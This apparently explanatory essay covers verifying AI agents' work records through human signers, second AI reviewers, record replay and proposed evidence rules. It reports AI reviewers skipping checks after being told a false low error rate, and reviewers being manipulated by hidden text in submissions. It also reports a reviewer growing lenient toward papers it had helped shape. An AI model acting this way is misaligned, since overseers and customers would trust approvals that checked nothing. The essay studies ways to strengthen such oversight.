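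This check works because it compares two records that should agree but have different origins. The agent's list of exclusions came through the harness, while the table is the file the analysis used. Rereading the list, however carefully, would have added nothing. A laboratory could write down a handful of such comparisons for each kind of analysis, so that the signer doesn't have to think of them herself. To avoid the problem the nurses had, she should do the count before she reads the agent's conclusion.

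Planted errors would show how good the signer is at finding faults. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray displays in American airports to see how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the test's organisers know. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the people who review AI agents in the same way, by planting flaws in the agents' work and publishing the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They would also give senior staff deliberately bad proposals from agents and count how many the staff overrule.

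A laboratory could do this by mixing copies of old analyses, each with a fault added, into the records a colleague has to sign. It would need many copies, because someone who misses one error in seven would still catch all of 20 planted errors about one time in twenty. The faults should resemble real ones and include missing steps as well as wrong ones. If nobody catches the missing steps, the laboratory has learned that its signers need another source of information, which training them would not have revealed. People tend to be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors they usually catch.

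Finally, the laboratory should record refusals and the reasons for them. If its files contain 2,000 signed agent records and no unsigned ones, an outsider cannot tell whether the agents were excellent, the signers were careless, or somebody deleted the failures. Recorded refusals show that the signers were able to say no, and the reasons show what they were looking at. The form should also have room for doubts. The participant who saw that the agent was on the wrong website and trusted it anyway could have noted the problem on the form, which would have helped a later reader of the aquarium answer.

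## What a second AI system's countersignature attests

A laboratory with too few people to read its agent records could have a second AI system read them all and add a digital signature and the word "verified" to each. That word might mean that the system read the record, looked up some of the facts at their source, or ran the work again.

### Reading, looking up and rerunning

A system that only reads the 42 nM record is in much the same position as the colleague who signs it "read and understood", and it would miss the fourth exclusion for the same reason. But if the harness keeps a copy of the model's input, anyone can check that it included the whole record, and the colleague can offer no such check. That supports "I read it" in a thin sense, but not "I understood it". The models that read the Hearsay records usually named the software fault correctly but greatly overestimated how much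 of their evidence came from tool output.

A system that looks things up can go outside the record to count the rows in the fitted table, which would reveal the missing well, or to open the raw reading for a single well. Each lookup tests one small piece of the work, so it supports a narrow version of the fifth statement: "I repeated this part." A system that looked up four wells should list those four in its signature.

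A system that applies the written rule to the raw readings gets 61 nM and can make the fifth statement about the whole analysis.

The other two statements depend less on what the second system can do. A timestamp proves that the record existed, so that statement needs no AI. No witness who arrives the next morning can honestly sign "I saw the work happen," so a second system could sign it only if it had followed the agent's commands overnight.

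### What more lookups bought

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how many errors an AI reviewer corrects when it can look up only a few facts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs with nine figures: the quarterly revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The companies filed their accounts after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer could not have memorised the answers.

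Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company, or two swapped digits. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line of one company's accounts, and nine lookups covered every line. A fixed program then compared the finished brief with the filings. The experiment took 540 separate sessions, but it tested each number of lookups on only 25 faulty briefs.

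| Lookups | Errors corrected, of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 (32%) |
| 3 | 12 (48%) |
| 9 | 25 (100%) |

With one lookup, the reviewer did better than chance. A line picked at random would have exposed the error about 15% of the time, so something in the brief must have helped the reviewer decide where to look. Three random lines would have exposed the error at most 45% of the time, so with three lookups the reviewer's choices added little.

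Lijo concludes that each extra lookup helps less than the one before. The data support this only for the drop from the first lookup, which produced eight corrections, to the second. Each lookup from the second through the ninth produced about two. At least for work like this, a laboratory would be making a mistake if it stopped after three lookups on the assumption that it already had most of the benefit.

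Some errors were easier to find than others. A figure copied from another company appears twice in the brief, and across the sessions with lookups the reviewer corrected 89% of these errors, compared with 44 to 67% for the other kinds. The zero in the first row looks worse than it is, because an error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure. A reviewer without lookups could hardly do that, even if it noticed the repetition.

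Still, a reviewer that made one lookup per brief would have passed 17 of the 25 faulty briefs, and it could truthfully have signed each one "spot-checked, no errors found."

### A reviewer that trusted the drafts

The reviewer's instructions can matter as much as its abilities. Lijo's prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27/600). The prompt also stated how often the drafts were wrong. The reviewer's behavior mostly fit this calculation. In 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

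Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer corrected all 12. When the prompt gave a false rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and left nine of the 12 errors uncorrected.

Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing, and seven errors got through. Removing the claim might work better. Lijo cites research by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) on AI code review, in which deleting misleading information restored the reviewers' ability to find faults, but a warning did not.

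Skipping the check would have been the better trade-off if 3% of briefs really had been wrong, so the reviewer was not careless. It missed errors only when it didn't open the lines that exposed them, and it corrected the error in all 20 cases where it did. A company that writes the second system's prompt can therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, how much its "witness" checks. A customer should ask to see the prompt and the number of lookups. In this experiment the tool server counted the lookups, so the count didn't depend on the reviewer's own report.

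The results come from testing one reviewer model on planted errors. Lijo had hoped to study natural errors too, but the model that wrote the ordinary drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. The reviewer checked every line of 20 of those drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting with one model and reviewing with the other cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. By Lijo's calculation, 140 clean briefs are enough to say with 95% confidence that the drafter errs less than 2.1% of the time, so a countersignature on every brief was not worth the cost, though someone had to check the 140 briefs to find that out.

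### AI reviews of research

Research is often harder to check than a company's revenue, which has one right value on a line that the reviewer can look up. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several tests of AI reviewers on research. Most of those tests used older models than Gusev and Bernal Neira did.

In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested automated checkers of research code. Given the execution logs, the checkers detected nearly all the planted execution failures, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In *NovGauge* (2026), 18 models judged whether a paper's ideas were new compared with an earlier source. Their verdicts were often right, but the evidence and reasoning they gave supported those verdicts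 much less often.

These systems did best at finding technical faults and failures in running code. A second system would probably detect it if the agent in the 42 nM case had misapplied the exclusion rule to one of the three listed wells. It is less likely to detect that 42 nM is low for this compound, unless someone includes the earlier results in its input. The NovGauge result is also a reason to ask the second system to include its reasons with its signature, because without them a person can't discover that it approved a record for a bad reason.

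Gusev and Bernal Neira report that text hidden in a submission can manipulate AI reviewers. An agent's record contains a lot of text from sources such as web pages, files and the agent's own messages, and any of it could include an instruction to approve the work. A colleague who found such an instruction in a notebook would become suspicious, but an AI reviewer might follow it.

### When two models are too much alike

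Patent courts did not let co-inventors corroborate each other, because each stood to gain from the same account. A second model has no share in the patent, but it could still be disqualified because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on similar data shared errors, so more reviewers of the same kind added little independence. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes.

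A standard formula shows why a bigger panel would not have helped. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two if r is about 0.44. With that correlation a hundred judges would be worth 2.25, and no number of them would reach 2.3.

The same correlation matters for a single countersignature. Suppose an agent's built-in reviewer and a second system each miss half of all errors. If their misses were unrelated, 25% of errors would get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, 36% would. The second system is still useful, but it catches just over a quarter of the errors the first reviewer missed, rather than the half it would catch if their misses were unrelated.

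Models can also lose their independence by working together. ScientistTwo, a Google system that writes machine-learning papers, uses an AI reviewer to improve its drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that this reviewer accepted 92% of the finished papers, while another AI reviewer, which the developers had kept out of the process, accepted 72%. One reviewer may simply be stricter, which could explain part of the gap, but revising papers to satisfy a reviewer should also make that reviewer more likely to accept them. The reviewer is like a colleague who can no longer witness an invention after suggesting an improvement to it.

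A laboratory can avoid this by starting the second system in a new session, without the agent's conclusions. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project, an agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and some of the reviewers ran on a different company's model. The two researchers believe this reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

Using a second system from a different company does not prevent errors caused by shared instructions. If the laboratory gives both systems an outdated exclusion rule, they will agree on the wrong number. The same is true of an ambiguous task, such as the question about aquarium passes that did not mention where the family lived.

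A blanket rule against countersignatures from copies of the same model, like the rule against co-inventors as witnesses, would be too strict for some statements. If two copies each run a command that counts the rows in a table, the answer comes from the table rather than from their shared training. Shared training matters much more when the second system attests that the analysis was reasonable, because the evidence is then its own judgement.

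For judgements of that kind, the laboratory could plant the same 100 errors for both systems and compare what each misses. If each misses 20 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about four of the same errors. If both miss the same 16, the second system catches only four of the 20 errors that the first misses, and the laboratory should describe the second system's countersignature in those terms. Lijo's experiment could not detect this kind of problem, because the errors were planted and did not come from a model with the reviewer's own blind spots.

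### Running the work again

When an agent runs an ordinary program to count rows, compute a hash or check a formal proof, rerunning it normally gives the same output if the input, software versions and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) are the same. The model's own messages usually vary from run to run, and so can anything that depends on a web page or a live database. Other steps, such as ordering a compound or sending an email, should not be repeated.

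A second system can avoid the model's variability by replaying the agent record. It runs the recorded commands in order on a fresh copy of the raw data, without using a model to choose the next step. In the 42 nM case, the recorded commands load 96 readings, remove three wells and fit the curve. The command that removed the fourth well is missing from the record. The replay therefore fits 93 readings and gives 61 nM, so the recorded commands cannot have produced the reported number.

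Replaying the listed commands on the raw data is a better test than rerunning the agent's saved script on the table it had already cleaned. The replay takes little effort and can find an omission that reading the list would not reveal, because the raw data and the final number both come from outside the list. It finds only omissions that change the result. If the agent had tried 25 other analyses and left them out of the record, the replay would still match the final number.

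A failed replay does not show why it failed. The record may lack a step, or someone may have updated the software or corrected the data since. Failures are common even in published research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study by Stodden, Seiler and Ma, who asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. They also cite Huang (2026), whose agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Someone still has to work out whether each concern comes from an error in the paper or an error by the agent.

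A mismatch means even less if the second system gives the whole task to a new agent, which may make different but defensible choices. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems if both systems run on the same model. A countersignature would be most useful if the second system stated exactly what it repeated, for example: "I ran the 14 recorded commands on the raw readings and got 61 nM, not 42."

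### Questioning a model instead of a witness

A notebook witness could be wrong or dishonest, but a lawyer could question him under oath. In the uranium case, one objection was enough to make Walton Rodger admit that he knew only what the inventors had reported to him. The committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts wrote in May 2026 that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

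If a laboratory preserved the exact version of the model, its instructions and the record it received, the other side could submit the same record a hundred times and count how often the model approves it. They could also add the fourth exclusion to the list and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody can test a human witness in this way. The preserved model would also have learned nothing since it signed. In Gordon Gould's case, by contrast, the judges could not tell how much the experts were reading their later knowledge of lasers into his 1957 notebook.

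But the preserved model has no memory of its first review. If a lawyer asks why it approved the record, it generates a new explanation, which may have little to do with what produced the original verdict. The procedure is closer to testing a breathalyser than to questioning a witness. It also requires the model's owner to keep old versions running and let an opponent use them. The committee's draft guidance covers some of this. Judges would consider what records an AI system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to it.

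A model cannot commit perjury, pay damages or lose its job. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that people rarely check a human reviewer's reputation against anything, while they can measure an agent's error rate directly. That is a good reason to rely on a well-tested system, but it does not replace liability, which requires someone to answer for a particular mistake and compensate those it harms. They also accept that a person or an institution must remain responsible for acting on a review. The countersignature should therefore name whoever runs the second system and takes responsibility for it.

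### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. It applies when an expert relies on AI, but does not clearly apply when a party submits a system's output directly or through someone who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability requirement to those cases.

Under the committee's latest draft, a party who offers AI output without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof might be enough, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

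Suppose the laboratory had a clerk, whose only role was to start the program, present a second model's statement that all of the agent's exclusions complied with the rule. Under the draft, the laboratory would have to prove that the model makes such judgements reliably, and a valid digital signature would not be enough. The draft note makes the same distinction about certified computer output, which can be authentic but unreliable.

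Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead, according to his summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A witness generally cannot testify to what another person told her, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing framework to decide which to admit. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination. Bellin's approach would at least make courts treat "the second model approved it" with the caution they apply to "my colleague told me it was fine".

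Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to republish it until experts had examined it. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

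The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). A second system's countersignature could fall into either category, since it might confirm a count of 92 rows, which is an ordinary use of software, or judge the analysis sound, which is an AI-generated conclusion. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). For now, a party who wants a federal court to rely on a second system's review can still call an expert who used it, and the other side can cross-examine that expert.
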